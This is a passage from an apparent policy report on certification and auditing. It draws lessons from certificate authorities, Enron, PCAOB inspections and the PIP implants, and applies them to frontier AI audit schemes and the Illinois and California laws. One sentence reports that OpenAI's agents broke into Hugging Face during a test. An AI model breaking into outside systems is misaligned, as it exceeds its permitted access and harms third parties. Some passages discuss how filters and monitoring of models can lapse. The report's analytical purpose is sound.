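The browsers later acted against much larger authorities. In January 2017 a post on Mozilla's public mailing list drew attention to suspicious certificates from Symantec, which also owned the VeriSign and Thawte brands. Some were for web addresses whose owners had not requested them (Böck, *Google plans to distrust all current Symantec certificates*, 2017). According to Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), the investigation found that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known about their security weaknesses for some time. RINA had similarly relied on a subcontractor in Karachi.

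This was a repeat offence for Symantec. In 2015 Google had found in the public logs that one of Symantec's brands had prepared a certificate for google.com without Google's permission.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) describes six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve before Entrust's removal, which did not follow a break-in. Entrust had documented these problems in its public incident reports.

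| Authority | Notice before full removal | What happened to existing certificates |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | A few days | Browsers rejected them at once |
| Symantec | About 15 months from the agreed plan | Chrome rejected the oldest in April 2018 and nearly all the rest that October |
| Entrust | About four and a half months | Chrome continued to accept those issued before the cut-off |

The browsers gave more notice when the danger was less immediate, so websites had time to replace their certificates. For Entrust, Chrome used the log timestamps to decide which certificates were old enough to remain trusted. Somebody else signs these timestamps, so an authority cannot backdate them the way it can backdate a certificate.

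Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce the problem further, because a bad certificate soon expires even if no one withdraws it. In 2025 browser makers and certificate authorities voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a new website certificate in stages, from 398 days to 47 by 2029.

### Why authorities take the threat seriously

A certificate authority has little left to sell once the main browsers reject its certificates, because websites need to work for all their visitors. A few browser makers can therefore impose a penalty that millions of separate users could not. TRUSTe's users had no one to act for them in this way, and TRUSTe hardly ever revoked a seal. Browser makers also don't depend on fees from the authorities they judge, and websites can easily buy a certificate from another authority.

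Public evidence makes it easier for browser makers to act together, because each can check it and reach the same decision. If only one browser rejected a large authority, its users would see warnings on sites that still worked in other browsers, and some would switch. *Symantec Legacy PKI*, a page from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes Symantec's removal as the result of a consensus among browsers.

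### The power of browser makers

Ken Dawber, a reader of Mozilla's post on DigiNotar, objected that Mozilla was acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner" by removing DigiNotar from its products. He thought outside parties should decide such cases, and pointed out that removal also hurt innocent customers. He suggested that another competent authority could take over DigiNotar temporarily. Daniel Veditz defended the removal, replying that a takeover would not deal with the unknown fraudulent certificates already in use. He added that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products, and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

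Veditz was right about the emergency, but his last point is weaker when all the main browsers act together. A Symantec customer could not avoid the decision by recommending a different browser to its visitors. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it has a stake in what happens to its competitors.

The Dutch minister was uneasy that no public regulator oversaw ordinary website certificates while private, mostly American browser makers had so much influence. She wanted European law to provide a basis for supervision. A 2024 EU regulation now requires browsers to recognise certain certificates from government-supervised authorities. Many security researchers opposed this requirement because it could make a bad authority harder to remove.

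Better procedure could address much of the objection. In Symantec's case, Google proposed action in March 2017, settled on a final plan that July after debate on a public forum, and published its reasons. An independent appeal would be a further safeguard, provided browsers could block an authority during the appeal.

### When an AI audit goes out of date

An AI model can change much faster than a factory. Developers retrain it, connect it to new tools and adjust its filters, often without changing its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If a developer updated its system every week and each update had a 2% chance of undermining the audit, the audit would have a 59% chance of still holding after six months and a 35% chance after a year (0.98<sup>26</sup> and 0.98<sup>52</sup>).

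One proposal is that auditors should list the assumptions behind every finding, and that the finding should lapse automatically when one of them fails. For example, an auditor might find that a model is of little help to attackers as long as a particular filter is on and the model cannot run code. If the developer then lets the model run code, the finding lapses, even if its expiry date is months away.

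Automatic lapse also makes a scheme owner's hesitation to withdraw certificates less of a problem, because the owner does not have to accuse the developer of anything. A developer that wants its certificate back has to show that the finding still holds.

The proposal combines periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance, with automated monitoring of things that change quickly, such as a model's behaviour and settings. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews. A scheme would need a more detailed list, which might look like this:

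| Change | Why the finding may no longer hold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model may have gained abilities or become less likely to refuse | Repeat the tests for dangerous abilities |
| New tools or permissions | The model can now do things it could previously only describe | Test the model with those tools |
| A weaker filter or monitoring system | The auditor assumed the old one was working | Suspend the finding until the auditor tests the replacement |
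| Release of the model's weights | Users can remove the developer's safeguards | Carry out a full review before release |
| A new method of attack, or a fault in the original test | The auditor's result may be wrong | Repeat the affected tests |
| A serious incident | The safeguards may have failed | Investigate, and suspend the finding if the cause is unknown |

If triggers are too sensitive, a developer might delay an urgent security fix to avoid losing its certificate. The scheme could let the developer install the fix immediately and have the auditor review it within, say, two weeks. Minor updates might need only an automatic repeat of the main tests.

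The developer will usually be the first to know about a change, just as DigiNotar was the first to know about its break-in. A public log could help here too. The developer would publish a fingerprint of each version of the model and its settings before using it, and the auditor would list the versions its finding covered. But customers using the model over the internet couldn't check the version themselves, as a browser can check a website certificate it receives, because they see only the model's answers. Someone with access to the developer's servers would have to confirm that the logged version was the one running.

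### Who could refuse an uncertified model

Cloud providers are the closest equivalent to browser makers, because a few of them supply much of the computing that AI developers need and sell access to the developers' models. But Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so they would lose money by refusing those companies' models. Google would also be judging models that compete with its own.

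Large customers have fewer conflicts of interest, but a bank or hospital group can do little alone. Switching models is also harder than replacing a website certificate. Several large customers could agree to buy only models with a current audit. Insurers could refuse cover when an audit lapses, which would give customers a financial reason to care about audits. That works only if policies clearly cover AI risks, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests to exclude those risks.

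Governments could start with their own purchases. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence. A contract could require the supplier to report any trigger within a day and let the agency stop using the model until the review is complete. The agency would need a second supplier ready, as the Dutch government learned from DigiNotar.

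None of these buyers can refuse a model that a developer uses only internally. Such a model can still cause harm outside the company, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A cloud provider could cut off the developer's computing, unless the developer owns its data centres. Stopping internal use would probably require a law that lets a regulator order the developer to suspend the model.

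## Supervising auditors and making them liable

Auditors can be careless or dishonest too, so a certification scheme needs a way to check them and penalize bad audits. Most voluntary schemes leave this to an accreditor. US financial auditors mostly supervised one another until Congress created a public supervisor after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Courts can also order auditors to compensate people harmed by a bad audit, as French courts did after a company sold faulty breast implants.

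### How an accreditor checks a certification body

Accreditation usually starts with paperwork. In India, certification bodies that want to issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates fill in a form from the national accreditor, NABCB, called *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). The form covers the general rules for certification bodies and the extra ones for AI, clause by clause. Beside each clause, the certification body names the manual or procedure that meets it. NABCB's assessors add comments, and the form has room for two rounds of replies.

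Because documents show only what a certification body intends to do, the accreditor also visits its offices, reads files from past audits and watches some of its auditors at work on a client's premises (a witnessed audit). If the accreditor finds serious faults, it can demand corrections, suspend the accreditation or withdraw it. A suspended certification body normally can't issue new accredited certificates until it has corrected the faults.

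Auditors know when an accreditor is watching them, so a witnessed audit is a better test of competence than of honesty. The backchecks in Gujarat tested honesty because they came without warning. Reading old files can reveal some bad work if the accreditor reads enough of them. If a tenth of a certification body's audits were visibly faulty, five files chosen at random would have a 41% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>), and 20 files would have an 88% chance. A well-written report of an audit that never took place might go undetected in either sample. RINA was accredited, but that did not prevent the false certificate at Ali Enterprises.

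### The first accredited AI certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), contains the extra rules for AI. It covers auditors' technical knowledge, conflicts of interest, outsourcing, remote audits and the suspension of certificates. Nearly half of its 31 pages deal with how long an audit should take, including worked examples. That is a sensible priority, because cutting hours is the easiest way for a certification body to lower its price.

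*Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025) describes how Canada's accreditor, the Standards Council of Canada, accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, MHM Advisory, against a draft without waiting for the final text. The council had already run a pilot assessing both companies' management systems and individual AI products, and used the results to set requirements for auditors' competence and for witnessed audits. Britain's accreditor, UKAS, also ran a pilot before accrediting the certification body BSI, which announced its accreditation in November 2025 (BSI, 2025). The US accreditor ANAB accredited BSI in March 2026, and BSI (2026) claimed to be the first body to hold this accreditation from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

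One lesson of the Canadian pilot was that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general". Sartoretto reports that the council recommends pairing it, for riskier uses, with a sector-specific scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules. Accreditation can't make up for missing criteria, because the accreditor checks only how competently a certification body applies the standard.

### Accreditors need clients too

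Certification bodies pay their accreditors, just as companies pay certification bodies. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists the AI programme under ANAB's ordinary fee schedule, and SAAS also charges SA8000 certifiers. An accreditor that suspends a certification body risks losing that income. If one client brings in 30% of an accreditor's fees, the accreditor has a strong reason to give it another chance.

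The pressure is greater when a certification body can choose among accreditors. A body with three accreditations, such as BSI, has less to lose if one accreditor suspends it. However, BSI may hold three simply to help it sell certificates in three markets, and three separate assessments are more demanding than one. EU law limits the choice of accreditor by allowing each member state only one national accreditation body, which may not make a profit or compete with those of other member states.

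Accreditors in turn assess one another. Those that pass join an international arrangement under which members recognise each other's work. Two organisations used to run such arrangements, one for certification and one for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over from both in January 2026, according to the training company TRECCERT. Peer assessors understand the work, but they may go easy on colleagues who will assess them later. Financial auditors also reviewed one another before the Enron scandal.

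### Arthur Andersen and Enron

US law requires companies that sell shares to the public to have an outside firm audit their accounts, so Enron's audits were compulsory. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001, Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep such a risky client. According to notes of the meeting, they mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year, and they decided to keep Enron. Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March 2001, after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from any role in advising on it.

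Enron had hidden debts and losses in partnerships that its own finance chief helped run. In November 2001 it cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. By then, Andersen's staff in Houston had shredded large numbers of Enron documents.

The $52 million Enron paid Andersen was well under 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue of about $9 billion. A firm protecting its reputation should have been willing to lose the account. But David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built his career on Enron, and losing the client would have hurt him far more than the firm. A certification body can have the same problem if it pays staff according to the clients they keep.

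The accounting profession's own association ran a programme meant to catch weak auditing, in which large firms reviewed each other's work every three years. None of the largest firms had ever failed a review, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean one within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little remained of a firm that had employed 85,000 people. Its collapse left only four accounting firms large enough to audit most multinational companies. In 2005, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG over illegal tax shelters, but they accepted $456 million instead of bringing charges that might have destroyed the firm. The threat of closing an audit firm is less believable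 when its clients have few alternatives, and there are fewer experienced frontier AI evaluators than there were large accounting firms.

### What the US audit regulator can do

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB is legally a non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Most of its money comes from a levy on listed companies, so it does not depend on winning clients.

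A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a US-listed company. Inspectors visit every year if a firm has more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. They choose which audits to examine, often the riskiest, then read the working papers and question the staff. The inspectors publish the faults they find in individual audits, without naming the clients. Criticisms of how a firm controls quality stay secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year.

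The PCAOB can fine firms and individuals, bar people from the profession and cancel a firm's registration. The 2002 Act set the maximum fine for a firm at $2 million per violation, or $15 million for deliberate or reckless conduct, and inflation adjustments have since raised both. The largest fine so far was $25 million, which KPMG's Dutch firm paid in 2024 after hundreds of its staff shared answers to training exams.

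Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors, rather than the managers whose figures the auditor checks, must hire them. The Act also bans auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and requires the lead partner on an audit to change every five years. In terms of the earlier incentive condition, the Act made a client less valuable to the auditor and exposure more likely.

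### Did inspections improve audits?

The best comparison comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. For years some governments, including China's, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so auditors there did the same kind of work without inspections. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weak financial controls. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. He counted warnings and could not show whether each was justified, but the problem at Enron had been false reassurance.

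Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett reached a similar conclusion in 2020 from share prices. Prices responded more strongly to a company's profit announcements once its auditor came under the inspection regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

Supervision also drove weak firms out. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox counted more than 600 small audit firms that stopped auditing public companies between 2001 and 2008, and found that these firms had done poorer work than those that stayed. In a voluntary scheme, such auditors might move to a certification label that has no supervisor.

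Audits still fail inspection at a high rate, even though the regime is more than 20 years old. In 39% of the audits inspectors examined in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46% the year before. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors look for risky ones, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct.

Auditors also have reason to find out in advance which audits a supervisor will inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG obtained the PCAOB's confidential lists of audits it planned to inspect, partly by hiring PCAOB employees, and reviewed the working papers again before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019. A supervisor of AI auditors would need to choose its backchecks late and tell very few people which ones it has chosen. It should also restrict its inspectors from moving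 to the firms they inspect.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) supplied breast implants to about 300,000 women worldwide. For much of the 2000s, it filled most of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its approval documents. British medical experts later estimated that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture as other implants, though they found no evidence that the gel was toxic.

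EU law required an outside check before PIP could sell the implants, so this audit was also compulsory. The law left the check to private "notified bodies", which manufacturers chose and paid. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, the German company whose Indian affiliate later audited a factory at Rana Plaza. TÜV Rheinland examined the design documents and PIP's quality system. It visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never tested an implant or inspected PIP's business records.

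PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he had staff hide the industrial silicone and the documents about it when TÜV Rheinland announced a visit. In March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures, French government inspectors visited the factory and found containers of the industrial silicone. Mas went to prison for fraud.

An auditor could have caught PIP without finding the unapproved silicone. Each implant needs a known amount of gel, so the auditor could have checked whether PIP had bought enough approved gel for the implants it made. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had PIP implants, argued in a German court that the company's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland replied that its job was to assess the quality system and that PIP had deceived it.

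The German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law required. In February 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might break the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to find out whether it did. The court left it to national law to decide when a notified body that failed in its duties had to compensate patients. Schmitt then lost her case because the German courts thought TÜV Rheinland had had no evidence of a problem.

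French courts went back and forth:

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV Rheinland was negligent and must pay women €3,000 each as a first instalment |
| 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | It was not liable |
| 2017 | Toulon commercial court | In a second case, it must pay about €60 million to 20,000 women |
| 2018 | Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court | The appeal court must not have the last word, and a court in Paris should rehear the first case |
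| 2021 | Paris appeal court | It was negligent |

By the time the Cour de cassation ruled again in 2023, the finding of negligence still stood, and the remaining disputes were mainly about which women could claim and how much they should get. The women had waited more than a decade for a firm answer about liability. German and French courts had reached opposite conclusions about the same audits, so neither patients nor auditors could have predicted the outcome.

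In 2017, the EU adopted a regulation on medical devices that requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples. These checks address TÜV Rheinland's main weakness more directly than damages could, since courts can award damages only after the harm has occurred.

### Should auditors pay for the harm they miss?

The main argument for liability is that it makes careless auditing expensive. A patient can't bargain with a certification body in advance, so a court order is the only way to make the auditor bear some of the patient's loss. Victims also need someone who can pay, and when PIP went bankrupt, TÜV Rheinland still had money and insurance. Supporters of liability also argue that a certification body that sells confidence to the public should not be able to disclaim responsibility when people rely on it.

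The classic objection to auditor liability comes from the 1931 American case *Ultramares v. Touche*, in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Audit fees are small compared with the losses that may follow a faulty audit. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest US accounting firm, went bankrupt in 1990 while facing more than 100 lawsuits.

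AI makes the mismatch worse. Suppose an audit earns $1 million, and a carefully audited model still has a 0.5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. If the auditor had to pay for all harm by models it passed, its expected bill would be $5 million, and no sensible firm would take the job. If only negligent auditors pay, and courts wrongly find a careful auditor negligent one time in ten, the careful auditor's expected bill falls to $500,000. Capping damages at $50 million reduces it to $25,000.

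But a cap also protects careless auditors. Suppose skipping the expensive tests doubles the chance of a disaster to 1%, and courts always catch an auditor who skipped them. The auditor would then pay an average of $500,000 with the cap and $10 million without it. If the tests cost $600,000, the cap makes it profitable to skip them. To deal with this, Germany caps what auditors of listed companies owe at €16 million for ordinary negligence but sets no cap for gross negligence.

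Liability can also make auditors defensive. An auditor that could lose a large sum by passing an unsafe firm, but only a fee by failing a safe one, will fail many borderline firms or ask for evidence that adds paperwork but little safety. It may also promise to check less, which the Ontario ruling on Rana Plaza gives auditors reason to do. A law or scheme that makes auditors liable therefore also has to specify what the audit must cover.

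Insurance makes liability bearable for auditors, and insurers may supervise them by charging careless firms more. But insurers can do this only if they can estimate the risk, and they have little claims history for frontier AI. They may exclude it from coverage or leave the market, and auditors that can't get cover would then have to leave too. A shortage of auditors can quickly become a public problem. After the EU tightened its rules for the notified bodies that certify medical devices, there were too few of them to process all the devices awaiting new certificates, and in 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028.

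For AI, a reasonable starting point would be to hold auditors liable only for negligence, with a cap that would not apply if the auditor skipped a required test or signed something it knew to be false. Some victims would not be fully compensated, but they would still have a claim against the developer, which controls the model and usually has far more money than its auditor.

### The Illinois audit law

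In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as the main difference from the laws in California and New York.

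The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. From 2028, they must hire a third party every year to check that they comply. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result.

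These rules would not have stopped everything that went wrong at Andersen. A ban on financial interests clearly covers shares but may not cover a separate consulting contract, and the Act does not mention consulting. A developer may also replace an auditor after a harsh report without telling anyone why. It has a reason to do so, because it can be fined for not following its own framework, and the audit report would be evidence against it.

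The rules on access are better. The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive papers on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but makes the work harder to recheck later. The report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The Act does not clearly entitle either office to the full report.

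Under the Act, developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest developer covered and trivial for the largest. The Act sets no penalty for negligent or dishonest auditors and does not require anyone to license or inspect them. Only the attorney general can sue for the fines, and the Act gives injured people no new right to sue. It preserves their rights under other laws but does not specify whether an auditor owes them a duty of care.

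The legislature made some of these choices late. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, amendments postponed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Other amendments clarified auditors' qualifications and the protection of company secrets, after Anthropic, Republican senators and others raised concerns. The delay gives auditors time they will need to hire people.

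### California's two laws

In September 2026 California passed two laws that supervise auditors without requiring developers to hire one. Under the first, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), only auditors on a public register may sell or carry out audits of an AI company's compliance with state law from 2029. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the state can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond or correct the fault.

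AB 1405 has broader independence rules than the Illinois Act. It prohibits any financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement, and auditors may not check systems they helped to build. People who worked for the client on the matter in the past 12 months may not join the audit, and auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version would also have stopped them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. The audit report must list anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any gaps in access or evidence. But the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

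Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids overlapping rules, but it relies on the same supervision that applied to SOC 2 reports when the Delve allegations emerged. California should therefore check whether peer review works better for AI audits than it did for SOC 2 reports.

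The second law, SB 813, lets the state designate especially qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations". Participation is voluntary for developers, according to the office of the law's sponsor, Senator McNerney. The state has until 2028 to write the criteria, and it can suspend an organisation for reasons including conflicts of interest, misleading reports and poor cybersecurity.

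The first AI version of SB 813, of March 2025, let a developer escape liability for injuries if a private body had certified its model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) called this civil immunity. A later version made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The enacted text, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so a developer can present the audit in court and the injured person can challenge its quality.

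Dropping the immunity was wise, because it would have encouraged adverse selection. If a certificate protected a developer from a $1 billion claim, it would be worth $1 million to a careful developer with a 0.1% chance of causing such harm and $20 million to a careless one with a 2% chance. The careless developer would also pay more for a lenient auditor. The argument for some protection is that developers may not volunteer for audits that could later be used as evidence against them. The enacted wording gives developers a smaller reward for being audited, and a court is likely to be persuaded only by a good audit.

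| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers have an audit? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No |
| Who pays the auditor? | The developer | The client | The client, at market rates |
| Can pay depend on the result? | No | No explicit ban, but the auditor must be independent | No |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | None in the Act | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | Suspension or loss of designation |
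| Fine for the developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | None |
| Effect of an audit in a lawsuit | No special protection | No special protection | Relevant, but does not decide the case |

Illinois therefore requires audits but has no body to supervise auditors, while California has taken first steps toward supervising auditors but does not require audits. A developer could get some of the benefit of both by hiring an auditor registered in California for its Illinois audit, but neither state requires this.

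### A supervisor for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit could revoke auditors' accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They also propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialisms, so that a firm qualified to check information security could not automatically certify tests for biological risks.

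The proposal includes four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much an audit can establish. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this. Stating the level would also make liability fairer, because a court could hold an auditor responsible for the checks that level requires but not for missing a fraud that only a higher-level audit could detect.

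Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that fixed standards for AI audits are actively harmful because they multiply, contradict each other and go out of date. ChatGPT, for example, gained a new underlying model, image input and image generation in less than a year. Other people's software can also change what a model can do. AutoGPT, released in 2023, let a text model carry out multi-step plans, which the model's developer had not anticipated in its tests. Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep revising audit methods and give a say to people whom AI may harm. Auditors would examine how a company trains its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as well as the finished model.

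The case for a permanent board is stronger than the claim that fixed standards do harm. An outdated test can mislead people, but an auditor with no fixed test has more room to please the client. Courts and supervisors also need to know which rules applied on the day of the audit before they can call an auditor negligent. A board could keep tests current and still give auditors fixed rules by publishing dated versions and allowing a short period to adopt each one. California originally planned something similar. In 2026, SB 813 still called for a state commission to write both minimum and advanced standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the enacted law leaves the work to an existing agency.

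The developers and evaluators who understand frontier AI best would probably supply much of any board's staff, which creates a risk of capture. Organisations that propose supervisors also have interests. The California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names the non-profit Fathom as the source of SB 813, and one contributor to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues works there. These ties are no reason to dismiss either proposal, but auditors and their allies should not hold most of the seats on the body that judges them.

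A public supervisor can also lose political support. In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, though that provision was removed in the Senate. The PCAOB has power over auditors because listed companies must be audited and only firms registered with it may audit them. If AI audits remain voluntary, an evaluator that loses its accreditation can keep working for any developer willing to hire it.

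## Measuring whether certification reduces harm

The disasters described so far show how certification fails, but not how often, because investigators rarely examine audits that weren't followed by a disaster. Suppose that 10,000 certified factories have five fatal fires a year, and 10,000 similar uncertified factories have ten. Certification then prevents half of the fires. But someone who studies only the fires at certified factories will count five failures a year and no successes, because there are no reports of the five fires that certification prevented.

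Scheme owners also select cases, but they choose favourable ones. They publicise factories that improved after joining, some of which would have improved anyway. A fair test needs data on all certified firms and on similar firms outside the scheme.

### Finding a fair comparison

The simplest test compares firms before and after they join a scheme. It overstates the scheme's effect if all firms were improving at the time, as happened when palm oil companies pledged to stop clearing forest in Indonesia. *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector* (Stigler, Grabs and colleagues, 2026) compared plantations linked to mill owners that had made such a pledge with plantations linked to owners that had not.

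| Forest cleared for oil palm each year | 2001–2012 | 2018–2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill owner made a pledge | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.6 |
| Mill owner made no pledge | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.5 |

The companies largely kept their pledges, and clearing on their plantations fell by more than 90%. But it fell almost as much on the other plantations, which the researchers attribute to economic conditions and government policy. Subtracting one change from the other (difference-in-differences) leaves an effect of about 0.1 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points. The pledges may have had some effect, but the large fall in clearing isn't evidence that they did.

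Subtraction works only if both groups would have changed equally without the scheme. Researchers make this more likely by matching each certified firm with uncertified firms that had a similar size, location and record beforehand. But they can match only on what someone has recorded. If a careful new manager both applies for a certificate and fixes the machines, researchers who use matching will probably attribute the effect of the repairs to certification.

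Randomisation solves this problem. If inspectors choose which firms to visit by lottery, careful managers will be about equally common in the visited and unvisited firms, provided that both groups are large. Lotteries are rare in certification because firms decide whether to apply.

### Certified palm oil in Indonesia

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), whose members include growers, buyers and campaign groups, certified about a fifth of the world's palm oil in 2017. Its standard at the time banned new planting on primary forest and other land of high conservation value, but let growers clear some logged or degraded forest.

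In *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia*, Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues (2017) mapped 2,331 plantations and used satellite images to measure forest loss from 2001 to 2015. At 163 of the plantations, the mill had obtained a certificate or declared that it would seek one. The researchers matched these with uncertified plantations that were in the same region and had similar characteristics, including rates of forest loss up to 2008, the year before Indonesia's first certificate. Their model also controlled for lasting differences between plantations and for the effects of unusual years, such as drought years.

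Researchers estimated that certified plantations in Indonesia lost 6.6% of their remaining forest a year and would have lost 9.8% without certification. This one-third reduction was a better result than outside auditing achieved for emissions under Responsible Care. It came mainly from Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. In Sumatra, where certified plantations had less forest left, the effect was not statistically significant.

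The study found no effect on the clearing of peatland forest, though the sample was small. Fires were less common on certified plantations after 2009, but the difference had appeared several years before certification, so the researchers did not attribute it to certification.

The achievement was also small in area. In 2015 certified plantations held only 330 of the 38,286 square kilometres of forest left on Indonesian oil palm plantations, or less than 1%. By then certification had saved about 21 square kilometres. The benefit depends on two numbers:

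forest saved each year = reduction in the rate of loss × forest on certified plantations

Certified plantations held 330 square kilometres of forest, so reducing their annual rate of forest loss by 3.2 percentage points saved about 11 square kilometres a year. If they had held a tenth of the remaining forest, the same reduction would have saved more than 120 square kilometres a year.

Certified plantations had so little forest partly because they were old. Companies usually certified their oldest plantations first, and a plantation needed a working mill to be certified, so much of the land was already planted with oil palm. Between 2000 and 2015, certified plantations lost 84% of their forest, compared with 38% for uncertified ones. Of the loss on certified plantations, 97% came before the mill declared its intention to certify.

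Some growers may have cleared forest early because they knew the rules would soon stop them. To explore this, Carlson and colleagues matched plantations using only records up to 2003, before the RSPO existed. In this comparison, forest loss four to eight years before certification was 36% higher than expected on the plantations that were later certified. The estimated reduction in forest loss after certification shrank to 20% and was no longer statistically significant. These companies may have cleared the forest early simply because they were finishing new plantations, but if they were responding to the scheme, the main estimate leaves out some of the harm the scheme caused.

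Certification can also move clearing elsewhere. Stigler and colleagues cite later research which found that extra clearing outside Indonesia's official forest zone offset the reduction. The RSPO added much stricter forest rules in late 2018, so the earlier results may not apply to its current standard. Carlson told Mongabay in *Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much* (2017) that the findings did not mean everybody should abandon the scheme, but that the standard at the time was not enough for companies that had promised zero deforestation.

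Timber certification had similarly mixed results. *Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) found that Forest Stewardship Council certification in Kalimantan reduced deforestation by five percentage points between 2000 and 2008. Certification had no significant effect on fires and increased the area of small gaps within the forest.

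### Do management-system standards work?

Some studies have found benefits from certifying how a company organises its work. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared 3,709 US industrial sites, of which 151 had an ISO 14001 certificate. In 2000 and 2001, the certified sites were in breach of clean-air rules 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. The estimated benefit rose to about 25 days a year after adjusting for other differences between the sites and for their choice of whether to get certified.

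The adjustment therefore matters far more than the raw difference. It implies that the certified sites would have been in breach about 19% of the time without ISO 14001, a rate nobody can observe. The estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about four to 52 days.

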